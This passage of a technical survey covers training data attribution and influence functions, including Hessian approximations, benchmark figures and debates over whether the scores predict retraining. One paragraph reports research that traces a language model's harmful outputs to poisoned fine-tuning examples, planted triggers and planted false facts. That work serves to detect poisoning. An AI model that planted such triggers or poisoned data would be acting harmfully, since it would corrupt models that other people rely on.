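If a prediction depends on the input's nearest neighbours, removing them from the training data should change it. Rajani and colleagues found which training examples came up most often as neighbours of other training examples, removed the top 10% and retrained BERT. Its performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing the same number at random, averaged over three runs. They take this as confirmation that predictions depend on neighbours. The result suggests that frequently retrieved examples matter to the model as a whole, but they did not test whether a particular query's neighbours caused a particular error.

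Yadav and Chaudhuri tested individual queries by removing the 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours of each of 500 test images and retraining from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the prediction changed for 21.2% of the images when they removed one neighbour and for 19.5% when they removed 20, with no trend in between. The loss on the test image fell on average, although one would expect it to rise. They did not compare these results with the effect of removing randomly chosen images. Removing a single photograph is unlikely to change a fifth of all predictions, so most of these changes were probably due to chance differences between training runs. On handwritten digits, at most 1% of predictions changed. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a query's nearest neighbours caused its prediction, but it is too noisy to rule this out.

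For text, the search may not need the model at all. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi et al., 2022) tested methods for finding the sentences from which a language model had learned particular facts. On real facts, a standard search formula based on shared words did better than both embedding similarity and a version of TracIn. The comparison favoured word matching, since queries and sources often used the same words and the model had already learned some of the facts. With invented facts in varied wording, the model-based methods were much more competitive. Still, a convincing-looking list of neighbours is weak evidence about a model if a plain text search would have returned the same list.

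### Adding a training signal

Several methods keep the embeddings and put back some of what similarity leaves out. An early one, the representer points mentioned earlier, comes from *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which writes each logit as a sum over the training examples. If training has minimised the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the output weights $W$, the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero. Solving for $W$ gives, for a query $q$,

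$$f(q)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,(e_{y_k}-p_k)\,\langle h_k,h_q\rangle .$$

The bracket from the single training step also appears in this exact decomposition of the final prediction. The formula holds only if the output layer has reached such a minimum. It also treats the embeddings as fixed, so it leaves out any effect a training example had on the earlier layers.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes *representation gradient tracing*, a method for language models that uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding instead of the parameters. For each example, it joins two vectors end to end: the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, and the loss gradient with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response. The score is the cosine between the joined vectors of the query and the training example. In a classifier,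 the gradient of an example's loss with respect to its last embedding is $W^\top(p-e_y)$, which depends on the label, unlike the embedding itself.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned three language models on 4,750 ordinary instructions and 250 harmful ones, then tried to trace harmful answers to the harmful instructions. Of the 100 training examples their method ranked highest, 98% to 100% were harmful, depending on the model, compared with 43% to 56% for the best gradient method they tested. Their method did about as well at finding examples with a planted trigger, and nearly as well at finding false statements that the symbol for silver is Na. Using both vectors worked better than using either alone.

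These are impressive figures, but the planted examples formed a distinct group, and the test counts any member of the group as a correct answer. A method can do well by recognising the kind of example without identifying which ones affected a given response. Nor does a high score show that an example pushed the model towards the error. Apart from a scaling factor, the cosine of two joined vectors is

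$$\langle H_k,H_q\rangle+\langle g_k,g_q\rangle,$$

where $H$ stands for the hidden states and $g$ for the gradients. If the hidden states are similar enough, the sum is positive even when the gradients point in opposite directions.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, which comes from largely the same group, tests the signals separately. It combines embedding similarity with a training signal (how the training example's loss depends on the model's output), a behaviour signal (how the measure of the query's behaviour depends on the model's output), or both. The task was to find the 500 science questions with wrong answers in a set of 5,000. Rankings were scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is about 0.1 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. Similarity alone scored 0.100. Adding either signal by itself was not enough, but adding both raised the score to 0.984.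 Adding both also raised the score from 0.102 to 0.509 for another 500 questions, which had the right answer but an explanation from a different question. On mislabelled images, by contrast, the training signal alone gave nearly all of the improvement.

The choice of layer still mattered a lot. With both signals, the middle layers scored above 0.97 for wrong answers and the last layer only 0.320. Li and colleagues had found that the last layer usually worked well for their method, and had proposed choosing the layer whose representations differ most from those of the previous layer. People usually argue for the last layer because it determines the prediction, but that does not seem to make it the best place to look for the training examples behind a prediction. It is probably safest to plant a few known errors in the training data and check which layer works best for finding them.

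## Influence functions and how the inverse Hessian is approximated

An influence function estimates the result of leave-one-out retraining from derivatives of the trained model. Statisticians developed the technique in the 1970s and 1980s to check linear models on small datasets. Koh and Liang, who brought it to neural networks, cite an early paper with 24 observations and 10 parameters. The basic formula has changed little since, and most later work concerns its inverse Hessian, which is far too large to compute for a modern network.

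### Deriving the score

The derivation starts with the average training loss, including any penalty on large parameters:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i;\theta).$$

Assume that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise it. Now give one training example $z_j$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and fit the model again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z_j;\theta).$$

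Each example already has a weight of $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes $z_j$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_j;\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

If the loss has two derivatives and the change in parameters $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ is small, a first-order expansion around the old parameters gives

$$\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z_j;\hat\theta)\big]+\big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z_j;\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx 0,$$

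where $H$ is the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The first term vanishes because $\hat\theta$ is a minimum. The term with $\epsilon\Delta$ is the product of two small numbers, so one can drop it. This leaves $H\Delta\approx-\epsilon\nabla L(z_j;\hat\theta)$. To solve for $\Delta$, one has to assume that $R$ is strictly convex, with a Hessian that curves upwards in every direction. The Hessian then has an inverse, and the model has only one minimum to settle in:

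$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z_j;\hat\theta).$$

By the chain rule, the query's loss changes by its own gradient times $\Delta$. Writing $g$ for the query's gradient and $g_j$ for the training example's, the change is $-\epsilon\,g^\top H^{-1}g_j$. The influence score is therefore

$$I(z_j,z)=g^\top H^{-1}g_j.$$

A positive score means that extra weight on $z_j$ lowers the query's loss, so the example is helpful. Removing it raises the loss by about $I/n$, so the score has the same sign as the leave-one-out effect. Koh and Liang define their influence function with a minus sign in front and reverse the sign when they list helpful examples. If the behaviour measure is a margin, where higher is better, $g$ is the negative of the margin's gradient.

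A model with two parameters shows what the inverse Hessian does. Suppose the training loss has a curvature of 1 along the first parameter and 0.01 along the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Training example A has the gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 0.1), so their gradient dot products with the query are 1 and 0.1. The inverse Hessian divides each component by the curvature along that parameter, which leaves A's influence at 1 but raises B's to 0.1/0.01 = 10. B's gradient is small, but the training loss curves so little along the second parameter that a small extra weight on B would move that parameter a relatively long way.

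Neural networks rarely satisfy these assumptions. Koh and Liang show that when the parameters are close to a minimum but not at it, one further Newton step would move them by the amount above plus a constant. The constant is the same for every training example, so to first order it does not change the ranking.

The assumption of a small change can fail even for a simple model. Removing one patient out of 20,000 barely changes the weighting of the training data, but it can change the model a lot if few other patients constrain the same coefficient. For logistic regression, Park and colleagues start from an older, more exact formula that divides the score by $1-h_j$. The example's *leverage*, $h_j$, measures from 0 to 1 how much the example determines its own fit. In the hospital data, four children almost entirely determine one coefficient, so each probably has a leverage of around 1/4. Removing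 one would then change the prediction by about a third more than the influence function estimates.

### One inverse-Hessian-vector product per query

With $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, forming the Hessian takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. Koh and Liang's logistic regression for handwritten digits had 55,000 examples and 7,840 parameters, so the two steps together take about 4 trillion operations, which an ordinary computer can do. For ResNet-18, a fairly small image network with 11 million parameters, the inversion alone would take more than $10^{21}$ operations.

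Computing the score requires only the product of the inverse Hessian with one vector, $s=H^{-1}g$. Because the Hessian is symmetric, $I(z_j,z)=s^\top g_j$, so one can compute $s$ once for a query and then take its dot product with each training gradient. One can find $s$ without forming the Hessian by solving $Hs=g$ using only products of the form $Hv$. Such a product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, and automatic differentiation computes it in about the same time as an ordinary gradient.

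This still leaves one gradient to compute for every training example. In *FASTIF*, Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) used a version of BERT with 14.7 million trainable parameters and a training set of about 390,000 examples. Estimating $s$ took minutes, but the full search for one query took more than two hours.

### Conjugate gradients and LiSSA

The vector $s$ also minimizes the quadratic function $\tfrac12 s^\top Hs-g^\top s$. The method of *conjugate gradients* finds this minimum by moving along a series of directions, chosen so that each step preserves the progress of earlier ones. It reaches the exact answer in at most $p$ steps and usually gets close much sooner. Each step requires a pass through the whole training set, and using random batches instead adds noise that makes the method work poorly. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the quadratic has no minimum. A program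 can detect this when $v^\top Hv$ is negative for a search direction $v$.

Koh and Liang found a sampling method much faster. It is part of LiSSA, the Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm, and in its current form it repeats the update

$$s\leftarrow s-\alpha\big[(\tilde H+\lambda I)s-g\big].$$

$\tilde H$ is the Hessian on a fresh random batch, $\alpha$ is a scaling factor and $\lambda$ is the damping. The bracketed term is the amount by which the current $s$ fails to solve the equation.

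The scaling factor should be below $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the loss's curvature in the direction where it curves most. In the two-parameter model without damping, a factor of 3 would double the error along the first parameter at every step. This failure is easy to notice because the estimate grows until it overflows.

Stopping too early is harder to notice, because the scores look reasonable even though their ranking is close to that of the gradient dot product. With a scaling factor of 0.5 and a start at zero, ten steps give A a score of 0.999, almost exactly right, but give B only 0.49 instead of 10. B overtakes A after 22 steps and reaches 9.93 after 1,000. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* shows that stopping after $J$ steps has roughly the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha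 J)$ to the damping. In tests of a related method that simulates these steps, *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025) found that accuracy rose sharply over the first 200 steps and then levelled off. The number of steps needed depends on the model, so it is safer to double it and check whether the top of the ranking changes.

Random batches add noise, which averaging several runs can reduce. Koh and Liang used a single training example per step, 5,000 steps and 10 repeats, and so sampled fewer examples than the training set contains. Even one run identified the most influential examples, though with more noise.

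For larger networks, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, show that a batch can be too small for the method to converge at all, even with the right scaling, because the curvature on a few examples can be much greater than the average. They replace trial and error with a rule based on the largest eigenvalue and the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. Both can be estimated from Hessian-vector products. The scaling factor is $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, the batch size is at least twice the trace divided by $\sigma_{\max}$, and the number of steps is about $2/(\alpha\lambda)$. With a damping of 5, they recommend:

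| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Scaling factor | Smallest batch | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

These figures depend heavily on the damping, which Klochkov and Liu chose for illustration. With a damping of 0.01, the same rule would give about 54,000 steps for ResNet-18.

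Guo and colleagues found that a batch size of one was enough for their BERT model, with 1,000 to 2,000 steps and up to four repeats on separate processors. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Klochkov and Liu, who describe the batch requirement as mild. But Guo and colleagues measured error against whichever of their own runs used the most computation, and that run may itself have been inaccurate. Repeating a run also cannot correct the result if the run diverges.

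A poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can be worse than ignoring the Hessian. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, flipped 20% of the labels in text classification datasets and tested how well different methods found the flipped ones. Across four datasets and two sizes of fine-tuned model, LiSSA scored between 0.48 and 0.67. A method that left out the Hessian did better in all eight comparisons, scoring between 0.61 and 0.81. Other work cited in *HyperINF* (2024) also questions whether LiSSA converges in practice. It is hard to tell from such results whether the fault lies in the method or in its settings.

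### Damping and negative curvature

Damping replaces $H$ with $H+\lambda I$, which adds $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. One reason for damping is that a network usually has more parameters than training examples, and its Hessian then has no inverse, as Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri point out. The curvature is zero in some directions, and dividing by it gives an infinite score. Damping also penalizes moving away from the current parameters, so it changes what the score estimates.

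In the two-parameter model, a damping of 0.01 lowers A's score from 1 to 0.99 and B's from 10 to 5. A damping of 1 lowers A's score to 0.5 and B's to 0.099, which reverses their ranking. As damping grows, the ranking approaches that of the gradient dot product, which is equivalent to replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. With too little damping, a few examples whose gradients lie along nearly flat directions of the loss get very large scores, and small changes in the damping reorder the list.

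Negative curvature is more troublesome. Suppose a direction has a curvature of −0.02. A damping of 0.01 raises it only to −0.01, which leaves the contribution with the wrong sign and doubles its size. A damping of 0.0199 would make the contribution 200 times as large as without damping. Klochkov and Liu note that the negative eigenvalues of real networks are not always small, so a little damping may not be enough.

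The usual remedy is to replace the Hessian with the *Gauss-Newton matrix*,

$$G=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J_i^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p_i)-p_ip_i^\top\big)J_i,$$

where $J_i$ holds the derivatives of example $i$'s logits with respect to the parameters and $p_i$ is the vector of its predicted probabilities. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits but treats the logits as linear in the parameters. It never curves downwards, so any positive damping makes it invertible. For logistic regression it equals the Hessian exactly. In a network, the part it leaves out is small when the model fits its training examples closely. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, caution that the discarded part may still contain useful information about influence, because people mostly chose the Gauss-Newton matrix for its stability in training.

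No single damping value suits every model. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small network, Heo and colleagues tried values from 0.005 to 0.1, and Klochkov and Liu used 5 for models whose largest eigenvalues were in the hundreds or thousands. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) reports that accuracy often has a single peak as damping varies. Finding the peak directly would require retraining on many subsets of the data, so the paper proposes a substitute measure that needs no retraining.

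Researchers disagree about how much suppressing flat directions reduces accuracy. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri argue that the steepest few directions carry most of the influence, so the rest can safely be discarded. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* tested this on two sets of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, with a damping of only 0.0001. Keeping only the steep directions made the scores clearly worse at predicting the results of retraining. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri's compressed scores did find mislabelled examples well, but that may be an easier task, since the scores only have to separate wrong labels from right ones.

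More exact inversion does not always help. On neural networks, Deng and colleagues found that explicit inversion did no better than random scores in any of their tests, while conjugate gradients and LiSSA beat random scores at predicting the effect of training on subsets and at finding mislabelled examples. These iterative solvers may do better because stopping them early adds damping that the explicit inverse lacks.

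### Koh and Liang's checks on misclassified digits

Koh and Liang tested the formula on a handwritten digit that their ten-class logistic regression had misclassified. For each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that digit, they retrained the model without that image and measured the change in the digit's loss. The estimates closely matched the measured changes, both with conjugate gradients and with LiSSA. This was expected from the theory, because the penalty on the model's coefficients made it satisfy the assumptions of the derivation.

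They repeated the test on a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the images. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping term of 0.01. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

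This is a good result for a model that breaks the assumptions, but the test was easy. The network was tiny, and after each removal Koh and Liang trained the existing model for another 30,000 steps instead of starting from scratch, which avoids the noise of a random start. A high correlation also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. Later work on deeper networks has raised doubts about whether influence functions predict the results of retraining at all.

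Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss falls in a straight line to zero and then stays there, so it has no second derivative at the corner. For a misclassified test image, the influence function greatly overestimated the changes measured by retraining, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner and doesn't show how close an example is to it. They kept the trained model but computed the influence scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, which raised the correlation with retraining to 0.95. Many networks have similar corners in their activation functions, which are one thing to check when estimated effects are consistently too large.

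### Kronecker factors

LiSSA has to run again for every query. An alternative is to build an approximate Hessian that is easy to invert and reuse it. *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC, does this in two steps from the Gauss-Newton matrix. It first ignores all interactions between layers, so that each layer has its own block to invert. It then simplifies the blocks. If a fully connected layer has the input vector $a$, and $d$ is the gradient at its output before the activation function, the gradient for its weights is the Kronecker product $a\otimes d$, a list of every product of an entry of $a$ with an entry of $d$. The layer's block is the average of $aa^\top\otimes dd^\top$ over the training data, with $d$ computed for labels drawn from the model's own predictions. K-FAC replaces this average with a product of averages:

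$$G_{\text{layer}}\approx A\otimes D,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad D=\mathbb{E}[dd^\top].$$

Without damping, the inverse is $A^{-1}\otimes D^{-1}$. A layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights, so its full block would have 262,144 rows, while $A$ and $D$ have 512 rows each.

The replacement is exact only if $aa^\top$ and $dd^\top$ are uncorrelated across examples. Suppose a single weight has $a^2=3$ and $d^2=1$ on half the examples and the reverse on the other half. The true curvature is the average of $a^2d^2$, which is 3, but K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 4. The *eigenvalue-corrected* version, EK-FAC, keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but measures the curvature along each one again, which gives the correct value of 3 in this example.

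Hong and colleagues tested how much each simplification matters, using small networks trained on 1,617 images of digits, for which they could compare the approximations with more exact matrices. Better approximations of the Hessian consistently gave better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the error. This supports using EK-FAC, which corrects those eigenvalues, although results from such small networks may not carry over to larger ones. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors, so it still misses any interaction that does not fit K-FAC's structure. Researchers have still used it on language models with 50 billion parameters, where the alternatives need far more computation.

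Errors in EK-FAC are hard to see, because it returns a stable answer and has no number of steps to increase. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, by Wang and colleagues, addresses this with a method called ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to speed up LiSSA's updates:

$$s\leftarrow s-\alpha(P+\tilde\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G+\lambda I)s-g\big].$$

$P$ is the EK-FAC matrix, $\tilde\lambda$ is its damping and $\tilde G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix on a random batch. Ordinary LiSSA converges faster in directions of higher curvature. Multiplying by the approximate inverse makes the rates more equal, and if $P$ were exact, all directions would converge at the same rate. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha=1$ and equal dampings, the first step gives the EK-FAC answer and later steps correct it.

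ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, and a scaling factor of 0.01 worked in all four settings where Wang and colleagues compared ASTRA with LiSSA's basic iteration. The best factor for the basic iteration ranged from 0.01 to 1, and the iteration's accuracy was very sensitive to the choice. They measured accuracy with the *linear datamodeling score*. To compute it, they trained models on random subsets, each containing half the data, and took the rank correlation between the models' outputs on a query and the outputs predicted from the summed influence scores. Influence functions with ASTRA scored around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging the influence scores over several trained models often raised this to 0.6.

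The largest gain was on ResNet-9, a convolutional network, where EK-FAC scored 0.25 and the averaged version of ASTRA scored 0.6. Some of that difference may come from the averaging. But EK-FAC needs extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that derivatives at different positions in the image are uncorrelated, so correcting it plausibly matters most there. Wang and colleagues take their results as evidence that poor solvers explain part of influence functions' bad reputation. For convolutional image networks, EK-FAC alone now looks like a weak choice if there is enough compute for a few hundred more steps per query.

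### Fewer parameters or fewer examples

Computing influence for the last layer only also reduces the amount of computation. With embeddings of 512 numbers and ten classes, this layer has 5,130 parameters, including constant terms, so its Hessian can be inverted explicitly. Fitting the layer amounts to logistic regression on the embeddings, so the problem is also convex. However, adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the loss is flat in some directions and the Hessian can't be inverted without damping or a penalty on the weights.

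Koh and Liang used this approach for their Inception classifier of dogs and fish. It involved no approximation there, because they had trained only the top layer and frozen the rest. Guo and colleagues likewise froze the first nine layers of BERT. If training changed the whole network, however, last-layer scores, like representer points, miss part of an example's effect, and the calculation doesn't show this. To check, one can also compute scores for the last few layers. If the ranking changes substantially, the last layer alone is not enough.

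TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, keeps all the parameters but compresses the gradients. It treats the network's output $f$, the soft margin, as a linear function of the parameters near their final values. The network then becomes a logistic regression whose input features are the gradients of $f$. Because there are as many features as parameters, TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix that reduces it to a vector $\phi$ of $k$ numbers, which approximately preserves dot products. The score for one model is

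$$\tau_j=\phi(z)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z_j)\,(1-p_j),$$

where $\Phi$ stacks the compressed gradients of all the training examples and $p_j$ is the probability of example $j$'s true label. A positive score again means that the example is helpful.

Park and colleagues' method is close to an influence function with a compressed Gauss-Newton matrix. They left out the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ that the matrix would normally contain, along with the leverage correction, because neither made much difference in their experiments. They train models on random subsets of the data, average the factors $1-p_j$ and the rest of the formula separately across these models, and multiply the two averages. Finally, they move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest ones to exactly zero, on the grounds that a prediction usually depends on only a few training examples.

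The compressed matrix has an inverse only if $k$ is no larger than the number of training examples. If $k$ is too small, the random matrix distorts the dot products, and a different random matrix gives a noticeably different ranking. Averaging over too few models likewise makes the ranking change noticeably when the models are changed. The projection can also take more computation than the gradients. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri therefore keep only a random selection of gradient entries, and they found mislabelled examples about as well this way as with random projection.

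FASTIF, by Guo and colleagues, instead reduces the number of training examples to score. It finds the query's nearest neighbours in embedding space and computes influence only for those. Using 1,000 neighbours, faster LiSSA settings and four processors cut the search from more than two hours to about a minute and a half. The fast scores correlated almost perfectly with the full ones, but this correlation doesn't show which influential examples the neighbour search missed.

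Guo and colleagues separately measured how many of the examples ranked most influential by the full calculation were included in the neighbour search. With 50,000 neighbours out of about 390,000 examples, the search included close to 60% of them, but with 5,000 it included only about 20%. Both results are much better than random selection, which would have found around 15% and 1.5%.

When a prediction was wrong, the search also tended to find fewer of the most harmful examples than of the most helpful ones. The reverse was true for correct predictions. Guo and colleagues suggest that this is because wrong predictions tend to have a few very helpful examples and many moderately harmful ones. Someone tracing an error is usually looking for the harmful examples, which the search is more likely to miss. One check that takes little computation is to score a random sample of the examples the search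 left out. If any of them rank near the top, the search needs more neighbours.

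## What influence functions measure in deep networks

Koh and Liang's correlation of 0.86 between influence scores and the results of retraining came from a network with only 2,616 parameters. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) ran the same kind of test on larger networks and often found poor agreement. Researchers have since argued over whether the scores are wrong, the test is flawed, or the two measure different things.

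### The evidence for fragility

Basu and colleagues started with Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, because networks trained on it are small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers, one at a time. After each removal, they trained the existing network further and compared the change in the test flower's loss with the influence estimate. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with *weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters. Without weight decay, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation was 0.508.

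Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. Inexact inversion of the Hessian explained little of the drop, since the sampling method used in LiSSA did only slightly worse than the exact Hessian. Basu and colleagues point instead to the curvature of the loss, which grew with depth and would make a first-order expansion less accurate.

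They then tested image networks of increasing depth. The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the most influence on it.

| Network | Digits, weight decay | Digits, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
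| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, agreement fell with depth on both datasets. Weight decay improved agreement on the digits, but on CIFAR-10 agreement was higher without it for two of the four networks, so it does not reliably help. Each figure comes from a single test image. When Basu and colleagues tried several test images on the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, a spread as wide as many of the differences between networks.

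They also tried ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs, and found correlations below 0.15 for both test photographs they chose. But the retraining results were themselves unreliable here. When they trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one test photograph fell by 0.679. They concede that a change this large could hide the effect of removing one photograph.

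### Criticism of the test

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with network size, as Basu and colleagues had found, but the correlation did not fall with it, which counts against the curvature explanation.

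However, Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer of each Iris network and computed influence for that layer alone. That makes the problem convex, so they could easily have missed a difficulty that arises in the lower layers. On digits and CIFAR-10, they too found much worse agreement for large networks than for a small one.

Epifano and colleagues also object to how people measure agreement between estimated and measured changes. Basu and colleagues, like Koh and Liang, continued training from the existing parameters instead of starting again. During this extra training, the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped about on the digits, which suggests that the network had left the minimum it started from. The influence formula assumes that the network stays near that minimum. Rank correlation can also mislead. Epifano and colleagues show two cases with a correlation of about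 0.85, but the estimated changes match the measured ones well in only one of them.

They conclude that the flawed tests give no evidence that influence functions are inaccurate. The same flaws weaken the evidence that influence functions are accurate. Theory has not settled the question either. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) derives the exact distribution of leave-one-out effects for convex linear models with random Gaussian data, and leaves neural networks to future work.

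### Five steps from retraining to the formula

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for the sources of the disagreement. They turned leave-one-out retraining into the influence formula one change at a time and measured how far the network's outputs moved with each change.

The *warm-start gap* is the effect of starting retraining from the trained parameters instead of the original random ones. Leave-one-out retraining starts from the random parameters, whereas the influence formula describes what happens near the trained ones. In a convex model, both starting points lead to the same solution. In a network with more parameters than examples, many settings fit the data equally well, and the one that training reaches depends on the starting parameters.

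A toy model with two parameters, both starting at 0, shows how much continuing training without an example can differ from retraining from scratch without it. Suppose the loss is the squared error, and the model fits training example A perfectly when the first parameter is 1 and example B perfectly when the second is 1. Training on both examples ends at (1, 1), and training from scratch on A alone ends at (1, 0). But removing B and continuing from (1, 1) changes neither parameter, because the model already fits A. B's gradient is zero there, so its influence score is zero for every query, even one that depends entirely on the second parameter. An example that the model has learned perfectly can therefore look irrelevant. In a classifier the gradient seldom reaches exactly zero, but a milder version of the problem seems likely.

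The *proximity gap* arises because damping penalises movement away from the current parameters. The formula therefore describes a smaller change than further training would produce.

The *non-convergence gap* is the effect of the extra training itself, which changes the model because people usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. Bae and colleagues think this effect makes it harder to learn what the example did, and argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining for this purpose.

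The last two steps are ordinary approximations. *Linearisation error* comes from replacing the curved response to a change in weight with a straight line. *Solver error* comes from methods such as LiSSA that only approximate the inverse Hessian.

For logistic regression, all five parts were small. For the networks, which ranged from small fully connected ones to a two-layer language model, the first three parts were the largest. In most of these networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. In the language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest part. Wider networks had smaller linearisation errors, while depth had no strong effect on any part, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had found. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap.

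### The proximal Bregman response function

If the first three gaps are differences between questions, there should be a question that the formula answers well. Bae and colleagues construct one. Let $\theta^s$ be the trained parameters, whether or not training has finished, and let $f_i(\theta)$ be the network's logits for training example $i$. Written for extra weight $\epsilon$ on training example $z_j$, the *proximal Bregman objective* is

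$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big)+\epsilon L(z_j;\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF, gives the parameters that minimise this objective for each value of $\epsilon$. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at the new logits lies above its tangent at the old ones:

$$D_i(f,f^s)=L(f,y_i)-L(f^s,y_i)-\nabla_f L(f^s,y_i)^\top(f-f^s).$$

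For the usual classification loss, the label $y_i$ cancels out of this expression, leaving

$$D_i=\sum_c p^s_c\log\frac{p^s_c}{p_c},$$

where $p^s_c$ and $p_c$ are the old and new probabilities of class $c$. This is zero when the prediction has not changed and positive otherwise. The first term of the objective therefore penalises any departure from the network's current predictions on the training data, right or wrong. The second term changes the weight of $z_j$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they are.

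With $\epsilon=-1/n$, the PBRF describes how the network would change if one pushed up the loss on $z_j$ while holding its other predictions and its parameters as steady as possible. Leave-one-out retraining produces the network that would have resulted if $z_j$ had never been in the training set. If a mislabelled photograph shaped a network's features early in training, retraining without it could produce different features, but the PBRF penalises changes to the predictions that the existing features support.

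At $\theta^s$, the second derivative of the objective's first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$, and the second derivative of its third term is $\lambda I$. For small $\epsilon$, the minimum therefore moves by about $-\epsilon(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient of $z_j$. This is the damped influence formula. The derivation does not require finished training or a convex network, because the current parameters already minimise the objective when $\epsilon=0$.

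For each of several networks trained on handwritten digits, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations between the influence estimates and the change in test loss under three procedures.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
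| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The scores correlate far better with the PBRF than with either kind of retraining. The near-zero correlations with retraining may exaggerate the problem, though, because most randomly chosen examples have tiny effects that chance differences between runs can easily hide. Basu and colleagues tested the most influential examples instead and got a correlation of 0.87 for their small network, but it fell sharply when they tested examples nearer the middle of the ranking.

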